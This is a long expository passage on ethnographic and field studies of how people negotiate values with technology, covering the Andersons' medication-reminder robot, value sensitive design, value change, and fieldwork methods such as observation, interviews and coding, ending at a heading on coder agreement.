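# Ethnographic and field studies of how people negotiate values with technology

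## Machine ethics, fieldwork and the question between them

Ethnographic and field studies of technology examine how people live and work with machines already in use. Much of this research concerns values, which are the things a person or group considers important or good, such as privacy, dignity or fairness. Machines often conflict with these values, mostly in small ways, and people respond by bending the machine's rules, refusing its output, covering for its mistakes or arguing with it. Researchers observe these responses and record both what people do and what they say about it.

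Machine ethics studies how artificial systems should act where values are at stake, and how to build systems that act that way. Its usual method is analytical argument, which means reasoning about right conduct from principles, concepts and imagined cases, without new observation. The most famous of these cases is the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, though most are less dramatic. Scholars disagree about whether observing how people use real machines can add anything to such reasoning.

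### Three ways to build an ethical machine

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed systems that researchers had built or had specified in enough detail for someone else to build. It sorted them by a scheme that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach proposed in 2005.

In a top-down design, programmers translate existing moral knowledge into rules or formulas. A machine might follow a list of duties, as in deontological ethics, or add up the expected well-being of everyone affected, as in consequentialism. Such machines behave predictably, but human moral knowledge is seldom precise enough to code, so the programmer has to interpret it and may lose some of it. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns how to act from labelled examples, but it may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those examples. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches.

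Most of the systems in the survey were top-down. Hardly any followed particularism, the view that general rules are too crude and that each situation needs judging on its own features. Tolmeijer and colleagues say this is because general rules are much easier to encode than the ability to handle particular cases nobody has seen yet. Particularism is the moral theory closest in spirit to fieldwork, which deals almost entirely with particular cases.

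### A refused dose

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built one of the field's classic examples, which they describe plainly in the Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*. Nao, a small humanoid robot, reminds a patient to take a medicine and can e-mail an overseer, typically a physician, if the patient does not comply. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions.

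The program balances three duties: to prevent harm, to secure the benefit of the medicine, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, who the Andersons assume is a competent adult. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, obligations that hold unless a weightier one overrides them. The overseer enters in advance when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the dose could do, and how long before that good is lost. The program uses these entries to calculate how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and it recalculates as time passes.

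In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give each action one whole number per duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Suppose a patient refuses a dose and some harm will follow. Keeping quiet scores −1 on preventing harm and +1 on respecting autonomy, while notifying the overseer scores +1 and −1. Subtracting the scores for keeping quiet from those for notifying gives (2, −2), so notifying is two degrees better on preventing harm and two degrees worse on respecting autonomy.

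A plain sum would leave that case tied. What breaks the tie is a principle that the Andersons' software extracted from cases on which ethicists had already agreed. Under this principle, with benefit now included as the third duty, notifying is preferable if at least one of three conditions holds:

- it does better on harm by 1 or more;
- it does better on benefit by 3 or more;
- it costs no more than 1 on autonomy, and is no more than 1 worse on harm and 3 worse on benefit.

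The first row below extends the Andersons' case with a benefit difference of zero. The other two rows use made-up values within the ranges the Andersons allow.

| Refused medicine | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing it does some harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | Notify (first condition) |
| It makes the patient a little more comfortable | 0 | 2 | −2 | Do not notify |
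| It does a great deal of good | 0 | 4 | −2 | Notify (second condition) |

The first condition does not include autonomy, so if notifying would prevent even one more degree of harm than keeping quiet, the patient's wish has no effect on the decision.

The robot handles reminders by the same kind of comparison, and its decision can change over an afternoon. Anderson and Anderson wrote a scenario to show a fuller version of the robot at work. In it, a resident of a care facility is deep in conversation when the robot first reminds him to take his medicine, and he says he will take it later. The robot accepts the delay because little is at stake yet. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the man will soon be in much pain without the drug. He is still talking and ignores the robot. It explains the problem and, when he shows no sign of agreeing, reports to a nurse.

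The story follows the robot to its charger, where a fieldworker would have followed the nurse. She, or whoever else was in the building with a notebook, would want to know several things that the program has no means of finding out:

- Who reads the notification? The prototype sent an e-mail. On a Sunday evening that may reach nobody, or a relief nurse with thirty others to open.
- What does refusal mean in this household, or on this corridor? The man may have taken the tablet already. It may make him dizzy, or his wife may keep the pills, so that he has learned to say no to anyone else who offers one. And in the scenario he does not refuse the second time. He goes on talking.
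- What happens afterwards? The nurse could sit down with him for ten minutes, or write him up as non-compliant. He could start saying yes to the robot and putting the tablets in a drawer.
- Who made the physician's entries, and has anyone changed them since the prescription changed?

The Andersons could answer some of this, since they would not let machines decide anything on which ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson (2014) also argue in *GenEth* that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That may be right, but ethicists who agree about a case are agreeing about a description of it, in which someone has already labelled the refusal a refusal and scored the harm. Most of the fieldworker's questions are about that description.

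The Andersons' method gives the ethicist a way to add a missing feature. GenEth, the software that extracts the principles, detects a contradiction when two cases with identical numbers receive opposite verdicts. The ethicist must then find a feature that one case has and the other lacks, or use a finer scale for a feature already on the list. "The tablet makes him dizzy" could be added this way. But someone would first have to supply the case, and the Andersons' own check would not prompt anyone to do so. It compares the machine's choices with an ethicist's in the same dilemmas, so it cannot reveal a feature that the ethicist has also missed.

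### What the 2020 survey found

Tolmeijer and colleagues examined 49 papers describing 48 machines and concluded that the field focused on "one universal and objective moral agent". Hardly any of the papers offered a way to add cultural influences or a society's preferences. Almost all the systems were designed on the assumption that the user could not influence the output, and fewer than 17 percent let users give feedback. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a worked scenario or a remark that the results looked reasonable.

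They found that about half of the papers (51 percent) did acknowledge that ethical machines might differ in their ethics. The papers mostly meant differences that a designer could install, such as a system of duties in one machine and a calculation of consequences in another, or different duties in each. That is very different from a patient or a nurse being able to change the result.

Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded purely theoretical work from their survey, along with studies of people's moral judgements that did not feed those judgements into a system. Their finding therefore describes what builders did, and machine ethicists may have thought more about culture than is evident in the machines. Not everyone regards universality as a fault, either. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention an unsettled debate over whether the field should aim for a "universal moral grammar", on the hypothesis that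 all people share an underlying set of moral rules.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also argue that we need not worry too much about how to evaluate such machines, because extremely hard moral decisions are rare in ordinary life and, in many domains, lay people and experts largely agree on what decent behaviour is. This is an empirical claim. A refused tablet is an ordinary situation, yet it is not obvious that the patient, his daughter and the night nurse would agree about it.

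The survey is now dated, and the field has since moved towards learning systems. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews papers published before January 2024 on agents that learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties. It gives the number of papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another. It sorts them by technique, ethical theory, test example and type of contribution. None of these groupings repeats the 2020 count of systems open to users or cultures, so the review can neither confirm nor overturn that count.

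Two things in the groupings bear on it. First, thirteen papers drew their values from human experts or human evaluation, which gives at least some people a say. Second, the agents mostly learned in small simulated worlds. In two papers an agent learned to play a vegan version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical, and in several others an agent had to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at another agent. Vishwanath and colleagues complain that research teams rarely shared test settings and generally compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics.

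### Studying the machine where it is used

In *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI*, Royer (2020) argues that better algorithms are only part of the solution, because the values they are supposed to respect are ambiguous and sometimes contradictory even before engineers try to encode them. She wants researchers to also study the people and institutions around the algorithm.

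That larger object is called a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, roles, rules and routines through which it works. Cearns (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, retells an example from outside computing. An irrigation programme that began in Sri Lanka in the 1960s ran into trouble because settlers at the top of the system used too much water and left too little for those at the bottom. The layout of the canals caused part of the problem, and the rest arose because the programme lacked the procedures for sharing water that had long existed in the area. An engineer who inspected only the canals would have missed this second cause. By the same reasoning, the medication reminder includes the nurse, the pill box, the shift rota and the inbox.

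A field study is any study of a technology in the place where it is used. It may draw on interviews, counts, or the machine's logs. Ethnography is a kind of field study in which a researcher spends an extended period among people, records what they do as well as what they say, and interprets it in context. An ethnographer studying the medication reminder might spend months in one care home, long enough to learn which refusals the staff take seriously.

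A survey, by contrast, collects opinions about a described case. Robohub, a robotics website, presented its readers with a case much like the Andersons', in which Annie, an elderly woman living at home, refuses the medication her care robot has reminded her to take. It asked readers what rules the robot should follow. A survey like this can reach many more people than an ethnographer can, and with a good sample it can estimate what a whole population thinks. But people may act differently than their answers suggest when the woman is their own mother.

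A laboratory experiment does observe behaviour. Researchers could randomly assign half of their participants to a robot that accepts a refusal and half to one that reports it, then measure how far each group trusts the machine. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups is good evidence of cause, which ethnography cannot match. But the experimenter fixes the situation beforehand, and no participant has lived with the robot for a year or learned where to unplug it. Ethnography, for its part, covers few sites and relies heavily on one observer's interpretation.

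The approach predates the current interest in AI. In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people struggling with a photocopier that had a built-in help system. The system could detect only a few events, such as a button being pressed or a cover being opened. When a confused user happened to trigger the expected event, it moved on to the next instruction as if the user had done the step correctly. The designers had written a plan for users to follow, but users worked out what to do as they went. Diana Forsythe, also an anthropologist, studied builders rather than users. From the mid-1980s she did fieldwork among makers of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement as a set of rules. She found that they treated knowledge as something an interviewer could extract from one expert, and left out the colleagues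 and routines the expert's work depended on.

Suchman's copier and the Andersons' robot are both limited because much of what people do reaches them as one of a few signals. Robots like the Andersons' are no longer only prototypes, however. Berlinger (2026) describes ElliQ, a home robot that tracks its user's medications on its own and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. Researchers can now study the questions about the refused dose in homes that have such a robot.

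Fieldwork could clearly improve the argument in one sense. The Andersons' calculation gives notifying a better score on harm, but that premise holds only if somebody reads the message and acts on it, which fieldwork could check. Fieldwork might also turn up a consideration missing from the list of duties, or show what respecting autonomy would take in a noisy day room. Value sensitive design, a method for attending to values while building a technology, already includes a stage for this sort of empirical work.

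The more ambitious claim, that the way people settle such conflicts in practice is evidence of how to settle them rightly, is much harder to defend. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that wide agreement does not make a moral opinion true, since much of the world once agreed that slavery was acceptable. A practice can also be settled without being right, as when care home staff have got used to overriding one difficult resident. Can a study of what people do with a machine support any conclusion about what the machine ought to do, or can it only correct factual errors in arguments about that question?

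## What a value is, and what it means to negotiate one

Researchers who study values by watching people use technology have to recognise a value in what people do, and they disagree about what that involves. JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015), in *Values as Hypotheses*, found a growing consensus that design is not neutral, but no settled account of how values get into it. Some scholars hold that a product carries the intentions of the people or companies that made it, and others that it carries the preferences of its users. Others see values as ideals that a design can only approximate, or as positions that designers and the public have to argue for.

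These differences affect what a researcher writes down. Suppose she is watching the care home resident who is too deep in conversation to take his tablet. If she has come with a list of values, she will probably write "autonomy", but without one she might write that the staff never interrupt his visitor, who comes once a month.

### Starting from a list

Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington have been developing value sensitive design (VSD) since the 1990s. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define a value as "what is important to people in their lives", with a focus on ethics and morality. Designers who use the method carry out three kinds of investigation and move back and forth among them:

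- In a conceptual investigation, they analyse the central ideas. For the medication robot, they might ask whether respecting autonomy means accepting every refusal or only a considered one.
- In an empirical investigation, they study the people and the setting with any of the methods of social science. They might interview residents or follow a nurse on her medicine round.
- In a technical investigation, they examine the technology itself, by analysing an existing design or making a new one. They might notice that an e-mail leaves a permanent record of each refusal, which a word in the corridor does not.

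VSD also takes more people's values into account. It includes both direct stakeholders, who interact with the system, as the resident and the nurse do, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never use it but are affected by it. An indirect stakeholder might be the man in the next bed, who hears the robot announce what his neighbour is taking. The Andersons' calculation leaves him out because it scores only duties towards the patient.

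Friedman, Peter Kahn and colleagues tried this out in *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006). They pointed a camera at a university plaza and showed the live picture on a large display in an office, as a substitute for a window. The people in the office were the direct stakeholders, and everyone who crossed the plaza was an indirect stakeholder. The researchers surveyed and interviewed people about the arrangement, including passers-by. More women than men had concerns about privacy.

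The main difficulty is that many things are important to people. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that VSD's definition is vague and risks confusing preferences with moral values. A resident may care about taking his tablet with tea rather than water, for example. Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book on the method commits it to at least three universal values: human well-being, justice and dignity. That gives designers some values to uphold whatever people tell them, but they still have to judge whether the tea is a matter of dignity, as it may be in a care home.

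### Starting from people's lives

Early statements of value sensitive design (VSD) included a table of values that often matter in system design, among them privacy, trust, courtesy and calmness. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued that researchers who start with a ready-made list will tend to find the values on it and miss others that matter locally. They also thought that VSD gave too little guidance on empirical tools and wrongly put conceptual work before fieldwork.

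Le Dantec and colleagues supported the argument with three case studies. In one, homeless people in an American city photographed their daily lives and then talked an interviewer through the pictures. The participants chose the subjects, and the technologies that affected them ranged from cell phones to bus passes. A designer working from a list of values might well have asked about privacy on the phone and never thought of the bus pass. They concluded that methods like this can bring out local expressions of values, and that designers should look for these before they classify anything.

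VSD has since moved somewhat closer to them. Friedman and colleagues include ethnographically informed inquiry among the fourteen methods they survey. They also compare values to the threads of a spider's web, where touching one affects the others.

A study from El Salvador shows more fully what local values can look like. Since 2019, a project called Bitcoin Beach has been building an economy based on Bitcoin in El Zonte, a small surfing town. Its leaders promote it with four values: efficiency, trust, inclusivity and modernity. One employee explained that if people adopt the values first, they will not question the technology later. Garnham and Smith, in *The Social Life of Algorithmic Values*, used the same four values to study residents who had nothing to do with the project, all of them indirect stakeholders in VSD's terms.

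Ignacio Garnham recruited sixteen people aged 40 to 70, none of whom worked for Bitcoin Beach or used its services. They worked in pairs, each taking one of the four values and walking around the town for 30 to 45 minutes to look for changes they connected with it. Then they discussed what they found. This took one week of a two-month stay.

Much of the talk was about dirt roads. The project wanted to pave at least the two main ones, and its promoters told residents that this would reduce dust and improve access in the rainy season. None of the sixteen owned a car. They talked about children, who can walk barefoot on dirt because it does not get as hot as pavement, and who play ball in the street. The promoters also urged people to cook with gas instead of over open fires. A woman of 63 said that she enjoyed collecting the wood. It reminded her of walks with her mother, and she and her friends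 could gossip on the way without their husbands and children listening. A designer who recorded this only as "privacy" or "tradition" would miss what she stands to lose with a gas stove.

Starting from people's lives has its own difficulties, and this study has several. Garnham and Smith set a "contesting value" against each of the project's values, but the five they list (colonial, oppressive, deceptive, unsafe and racist) are accusations. Nobody in El Zonte thinks deception is good, so the reader has to infer that the speaker values honesty, or a say in the town's future. The sample also leaves out the younger residents who mostly welcomed the project, though theirs is lived experience too. The reporting is also inconsistent, since the sixteen participants included four men but the quotations come from men of six different ages.

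More generally, people can value something local that is unjust, and a researcher who only records what matters to a community has no basis for saying so.

### Trying a value out

Following the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, JafariNaimi and colleagues treat a value as a hypothesis about what to do, which remains provisional until action confirms it. They reject both the view that moral values are unchangeable truths and the view that values are just the preferences of individuals or groups.

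They criticize a habit they find throughout research on values and design, in which researchers first try to understand values better and then expect designers to apply them. According to JafariNaimi's summary of the work, this is a problem because the same value can be worth pursuing in one design and not in another. El Zonte provides an example, though Garnham and Smith do not discuss it in these terms. Promoters recommended gas stoves partly because they were safer than open fires. A 43-year-old mother also cared about safety, but she opposed the paved roads because she thought traffic would endanger her children. To decide what to do about the roads, people have to look at what is going on there and ask what the situation calls for, because a more careful definition of safety would not settle the question.

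The refused tablet shows how such a test might go. A nurse thinks that respecting the resident's autonomy means leaving him alone until his visitor has gone. She does so, and by six o'clock he is in too much pain to eat his supper. The next morning she asks what he would like her to do when he has a visitor, and he says she can put the tablet by his cup without saying anything. She now has a better idea of how to respect his autonomy in this situation, which she could not have got by thinking harder about the concept.

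JafariNaimi and colleagues support their position with examples and an empirical study of professional designers. The approach suits design, where people routinely learn what they want by making something and looking at it.

It is less clear what confirms a value. A scientist can check a hypothesis against a measurement, but the nurse has only the judgement of the people involved, who may disagree. The resident may be content with the arrangement while his daughter thinks it careless. Judging the result also means taking some other value for granted, such as freedom from pain. Pragmatists can accept that because they think any value may be questioned, but not all at once. More worryingly, a situation may stop looking problematic because the person who objected has given up.

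### When the technology changes the value

People judge a technology by values they already have, but Kudina (2023) argues in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* that using it can also change what those values mean, which she calls "value dynamism". A technology can lead people to reaffirm their existing understanding of a value, shift the emphasis among several values, challenge the dominant definition of a value, or arrive at a new one.

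Kudina builds on the idea of technological mediation, which holds that technologies help shape how people perceive the world and act in it. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher who developed this idea, studied ultrasound in pregnancy. He found that the way a fetus appears on the screen affects how parents deliberate about its future and what they think they are responsible for. Kudina adds that the values people use to judge a technology may develop along with it.

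Google Glass was a pair of glasses with a small display and a camera, which Google began selling to early testers in 2013. Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions of Glass in *Ethics from Within* (2019) and found people articulating new meanings of privacy. Glass probably prompted this because it made filming harder to notice. Someone who films with a phone usually has to hold it up where others can see it, but you may not know whether a person wearing Glass across the table is recording you.

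Kudina and Verbeek also wanted to address a practical problem, the Collingridge dilemma. As David Collingridge described it in 1980, nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is young enough to change easily, and by the time the effects are known, it is too entrenched to change. Kudina and Verbeek hoped that studying what people say about a device while it is still new would give modest early evidence of where moral views are heading.

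Online discussions are limited evidence, however. People choose to take part in them, and since few people ever owned Glass, many of those writing were probably imagining it. They may also have been expressing something they had always cared about but never had to defend, because recording a conversation used to take effort. If so, Glass revealed an existing part of privacy rather than changing it.

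Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, connect this account with the idea of values as hypotheses. Also drawing on Dewey, they describe values as evaluative devices that people carry over from earlier experience and share to some extent with others in their society. On this view, it is normal for values to change. People approach a new technology with what they learned from older ones, find that those lessons do not quite fit, and have to work out what matters now.

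Kudina herself raises the problem that if values change along with technologies, it is unclear by what standard anyone can criticise a technology. A company could sell cameras until people stopped minding them and then say that privacy had taken on a new meaning. One reply starts from *Understanding value change* (2022), in which Ibo van de Poel distinguishes descriptive from normative accounts of value change. His example is the birth control pill and its alleged effect on sexual morality. Historians and sociologists can study whether people's views about sex changed after the pill. Whether the moral values themselves changed is a separate question, and van de Poel thinks its answer is relatively independent of the descriptive one. Discussions of Glass can provide evidence about how people's understanding of privacy changed, but not about whether the new understanding is better.

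### What people do when they talk about values

Much of this research depends on asking people what matters to them, but discursive psychologists are wary of treating an answer as a report on something in the speaker's mind. They study what people do by talking, such as blaming, excusing or presenting themselves in a certain light.

*Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024) applies this approach to interviews in which designers were asked about their values. Many justified their values and explained where these had come from, but had difficulty describing how the values influenced their decisions. The article concludes that such answers may be a way of managing one's identity in the interview, and so may not reveal an underlying mental state. It names VSD among the methods that treat values as something researchers can identify by asking.

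The interviewees were designers talking about their own work, and a designer asked about values probably feels she ought to have some. A nurse explaining why she switched off one alarm at ten past four has less room to present herself favourably, though she may still be justifying herself, particularly if she thinks her manager will read the study. A resident of El Zonte complaining about Bitcoin in front of seven neighbours, or someone writing about Glass under a username, may also be justifying themselves.

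Such talk is still useful despite the objection. When people justify themselves, they give reasons they expect others to accept, so a researcher can learn what counts as a good reason in a particular care home or town. If every nurse explains a silenced alarm by saying that the patient needed sleep, then sleep is an accepted reason on that ward, whatever each nurse was thinking. But the researcher needs further evidence before concluding that the stated value caused the action. Better interview technique can help with this, and so can watching what people do.

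### What counts as negotiation

Researchers often say that people "negotiate" values but don't explain the word. Garnham and Smith, for example, write that residents' values could surface and "be negotiated" with those of the project, but they don't say what this involves. A usable definition has to exclude some things.

Value negotiation is the process by which people settle, in words or in action, what a value requires of them and of a machine in a particular situation. They need not agree or be happy with the outcome, and the arrangement may last only until the next shift, but somebody has to arrive at a way of acting. The machine's design limits what people can settle, but the machine is not a party to the negotiation. A person can also negotiate a value alone. A nurse who decides at night, without consulting anyone, to leave a refusal until morning has worked out what she owes the resident.

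The definition does not depend on any one of the four accounts. People can negotiate what a familiar value requires or discover a new one in the process, and the device may or may not have changed what the value means to them. The definition also partly avoids the discursive objection, because it refers to what people settle rather than to a preference inside them. The researcher still has to show that a value was involved, and quoting someone who says so is not enough.

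Observers can see value negotiation in at least five forms, all of which could occur around the medication robot:

- Argument. The daughter tells the nurse that her father's refusals are nobody's business but his, and the nurse answers that she will be the one on duty when he is in pain.
- Refusal. The resident will not have the robot in his room.
- Workaround. A care worker taps "taken" on the screen to stop the reminders, then brings him the tablet after lunch. The robot continues to operate as if he had followed the schedule.
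- Override. The nurse uses a function that the system provides to cancel a notification. Unlike the workaround, this leaves a record that she disagreed.
- Conditions set in advance. The resident accepts the robot provided that it never reports him to his daughter.

An observer who sees one of these cannot be sure that a value is at stake. The care worker may tap "taken" because the noise annoys her. Four other things are especially easy to mistake for value negotiation.

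In bargaining over interests, people know what they want and trade to get as much of it as they can. Night staff might accept the robot in return for a longer break. Such trades work best when both sides can measure their gains and losses on a common scale. *Value in Design* contrasts this way of thinking about value, which it calls neoliberal, with a pragmatist one in which people inquire together into the best feasible resolution. Real disputes often mix the two. Asking whether compensation would end the dispute can help tell them apart. If the daughter would withdraw her objection for a reduction in fees, she was probably bargaining, but if the offer insults her, she is doing something other than bargaining.

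In preference elicitation, a pollster or designer asks people what they want, but the people asked don't make the decision. VSD has a method for resolving conflicts called value dams and flows. Roughly, designers first drop any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to, then favour the remaining options that many stakeholders like. This takes minorities seriously, but the stakeholders don't resolve the conflict themselves. They might if they met, heard each other's objections and could change the options.

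Compliance means following the machine or the rule without considering what a value requires. A nurse who visits every resident the robot reports, because that is the procedure, is complying. If she considers leaving one man alone and then decides that the procedure is right in his case, she has negotiated, even though the result is the same. Counting how often staff follow the machine therefore cannot distinguish compliance from negotiation.

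People become habituated to something when they stop noticing it. Habit can follow negotiation, as when staff argue for weeks about notifications during meals, agree to leave them until afterwards, and a year later do so without thinking. Even if the agreement was a good one, new staff who pick up the habit have not negotiated anything and may not know there was ever a reason for it.

By this definition, there was less negotiation in El Zonte than Garnham and Smith suggest. In the discussions, residents argued about what efficiency or inclusion would mean for them, but only with each other and a researcher, and the project still made the decisions about the roads. One man said he could not trust the project because nobody had asked residents what they thought about paving. Some participants avoided the mural beside the project's headquarters because seeing it upset them, but this did not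 settle any question about the town.

The open fires are different. Promoters tried to persuade people to switch to gas, but a woman of 54 said she had no plans to stop cooking with fire, because it connected her with nature and her heritage. She had heard the case for modernity and rejected it, and she decides what happens in her kitchen. Another woman made the same choice, but her daughter saw things differently and no longer cooked with her, because she did not want to smell of smoke around her Bitcoin friends.

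### An ignored alert and a forced acceptance

In one imagined borderline case, a night nurse receives a notification that a resident has refused his tablet. She glances at the screen but does nothing and tells no one, and the system records only that the notification went unanswered. Whether this was value negotiation depends on why she ignored it, and the most useful evidence is how she behaves on other nights.

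| Why she does nothing | What she does on other nights | Value negotiation? |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that this man refuses at nine and takes the tablet at ten if nobody fusses | Answers at once when someone else refuses | Yes |
| She is sitting with a resident who is dying | Answers when she is free | Yes, about whose need comes first |
| Her manager has told night staff to leave refusals until morning | Leaves all of them until morning | No, this is compliance |
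| She gets forty of these a night and no longer takes them in | Ignores most of them, whoever they concern | No, this is habituation |

The researcher could ask her, but a nurse who has stopped noticing notifications may well say that she knows her residents. Her selectivity is harder to fake. If she reliably ignores the notification for one man but gets up for the woman next door, she is distinguishing between them for some reason, which the researcher can try to find out. She might simply like the woman better, so it would help to see what she does when the man's circumstances change, for instance when he starts a drug that he cannot safely take late.

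Her silence also means that she has settled only how she herself will act. The day nurse, the physician and the man's daughter do not know there was anything to decide, so they have had no chance to object.

In the other case, a woman moves into a care home where every room has the robot. She dislikes the idea of a machine reporting on her. The manager says the robot is a condition of living there. The only other home with a free room is two hours from her family, so she signs.

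The manager or the company had settled what privacy requires in that home before she arrived, so her signing was not value negotiation. She made a judgement only about distance, and her signature shouldn't be counted as a judgement about privacy. Similarly, if the project paves the roads in El Zonte, residents will walk on them, but that won't show that they have come to value efficiency.

Most people who deal with machines at work or in care have limited choices, so a definition that required complete freedom would leave researchers with almost nothing to study. A nurse, for example, can override an alert only where the software lets her and her manager tolerates it. The definition has to depend instead on whether the person could reasonably have done something else, which is a matter of degree. The signature would mean more if the other home had been twenty minutes away.

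Giving in does not always end the negotiation. Some weeks later the woman may turn the robot to face the wall whenever she has visitors, or persuade the nurse to cancel its reports on Sundays. She is still negotiating, within the limits the home has set, and a researcher who stopped observing once she signed the form would miss it. Or she may do none of this and say after a year that she no longer minds the robot. She may have found it harmless, or she may have stopped wanting what she could not have. Philosophers call the latter an adaptive preference, and many of them refuse to count it as approval.

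## How the studies are done and what each method can show

A researcher who wants to know why a woman in a care home stopped minding a robot could spend months in the home, interview the woman, film her with the robot, ask her to keep a diary, or read the robot's logs. Each method produces a different kind of record and is prone to different errors, so most field studies combine several.

People often call all of this ethnography. In *Work, Ethnography and System Design*, Bob Anderson (1997) thought this had caused a good deal of confusion among designers. He defined fieldwork as gathering material in a setting, participant observation as one way to gather it, and ethnography as a way of interpreting that material.

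### Watching people

In participant observation, the researcher spends weeks or months in a place and takes some part in its life, for example by laying tables or pushing wheelchairs. She takes brief notes when she can and writes them up in the evening. *Who is I?* (Joshi, Biggs and colleagues, 2024) describes working this way on small farms around Indianapolis. The lead author later expanded the jottings and mental notes from her visits into full field notes, and the team also took photographs, drew sketches and interviewed the farmers.

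The record is mostly prose entries, dated and written by one person. It can support claims about what people in that place routinely do and what they understand by it, including things so ordinary that nobody would mention them in an interview. But the observer chooses what to write down, often works from memory, and may record one striking scene while omitting many dull ones. She may also leave herself out of the notes. Joshi and colleagues mention another team whose first notes contained no emotion because everyone had "played it safe".

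In contextual inquiry, a quicker method, the researcher might accompany a nurse on her medicine round for an hour or two and ask about each step as it happens, such as why she skipped a screen. Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt developed the method for designers and modelled it on an apprentice learning from a master. The notes follow the order of the task, and researchers often turn them into a diagram of the work. They can show how the nurse does the job and what reasons she gives on the spot. The usual mistake is to treat the visit as typical. Such a short visit will probably miss rare events, and the questions slow the work down and invite the nurse to give reasons for what may be habit.

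In frame-by-frame video analysis, the researcher films a short episode and replays it many times, transcribing speech, pauses, glances and hand movements alongside the machine's actions. In her photocopier study, Suchman put the users' actions that the machine could detect in one column and everything else they did in another. A reader can follow two people as they work out that something has gone wrong while the column of detectable actions stays empty. The method supports claims about how a misunderstanding develops from second to second, and colleagues can check the analysis against the recording. But the recording omits everything outside the frame, including facts needed to interpret what it shows. For example, a resident who turns his head away from a robot may seem to be refusing it when he is turning his good ear toward it, as he does with anyone who speaks.

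### Asking people, or letting them keep the record

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher brings a list of main questions but follows up on whatever the person says. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) used a typical guide to ask students about getting help with their studies. The guide began by checking that the student had been in a certain situation, then moved from what happened to how it felt, and then to general reflections. The interviewers had instructions to ask one question at a time, probe for detail and avoid leading questions. In the care home, "Tell me about the last time he refused" would be a better opening than "Do you respect residents' autonomy?"

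A transcript supports claims about the reasons people give for their behaviour. Researchers go wrong when they treat those reasons as a description of the behaviour itself.

Diaries and photo elicitation cover times and places that the researcher cannot reach. A daughter might note each time she checks the robot's app at night, or a resident might photograph the things in his room he would hate to lose and then talk about the pictures, as the homeless participants did in Le Dantec's study. Because participants choose what to record, the entries and pictures can support claims about what matters to them. But people forget to write entries and then fill in the whole week at once, and they tend to photograph what is presentable. It is also hard to photograph something that no longer happens, such as a visit from the night nurse.

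### Posts and chat logs

Researchers can also collect thousands of online posts or chatbot conversations and sort them by hand, with software or both. Kudina and Verbeek's study of Google Glass drew on online discussion, and researchers have more recently assembled a corpus on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Each record is text with a date and perhaps a username. The collection can show which concerns come up and how their frequency changes.

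Usage data are much weaker evidence of why people use a technology as they do than of how they use it. Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which covers use of the company's chatbot, Claude, reported in September 2025 that "directive" conversations, in which a user hands over a whole task, had risen from 27 to 39 percent of the total. Anthropic wrote that users were entrusting Claude with more autonomy, but also that they might now be able to achieve more in a single exchange. The percentages are consistent with people trusting the chatbot more or with it needing fewer corrections.

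*Ethnography in the open science and digital age* (Jerolmack, Murphy and Reyes, 2024) introduces a comparison of two studies, one conducted online among followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory and the other offline with a different group. The comparison concluded that online work can be as rich in context as offline work if the researcher takes part and reflects on her role instead of just lurking. She still has to allow for people who lie about who they are, and some people don't consider their posts public even though anyone can read them.

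### From a field note to a finding

The following made-up field note shows how a participant observer in the care home might record the workaround of tapping "taken" early:

> Tuesday, 12.40, dining room. The robot starts its reminder next to Mr H. Dina taps "taken" without breaking off her story about the bus, and puts his pill on the trolley. She tells me, "He'll have it with his pudding." At 1.15 she gives it to him with the custard, and he swallows it. Nobody touches the screen again.

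The researcher first attaches codes, which are short labels for what is happening in a passage, such as "enters dose before giving it" and "keeps meal going". The first closely describes what Dina did, while the second interprets it.

After six weeks, she has used the first code 31 times. Staff made 22 of these early entries during meals and 5 during visits. These counts suggest the theme that staff protect residents' company from the robot. A theme is a pattern that connects several codes.

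Although the theme is appealing and most of the notes fit it, she looks for counter-cases. The remaining four early entries happened when there was nothing to protect, and all came from one worker near the end of his shift. She also searches for times when staff let the robot interrupt a meal, and finds nine. In eight, the reminder was for a woman with Parkinson's disease, who has to take her tablets on time. The ninth involved an agency worker on her first day.

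The cases involving the resident with Parkinson's are the most useful. If staff only wanted to silence an annoying noise, they would have silenced it for her too. The researcher can therefore reject that explanation and narrow the theme to the finding that staff in this home usually enter a dose early when the reminder would disturb a meal or a visit and they judge that waiting will do no harm, though at least one worker also does it to get home.

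She then looks at the screen, which offers only "taken" and "refused", and "refused" notifies the nurse. Dina can't enter "later". A physician reading the log would conclude that Mr H. takes his tablet at 12.40 every day.

### Measuring agreement between coders

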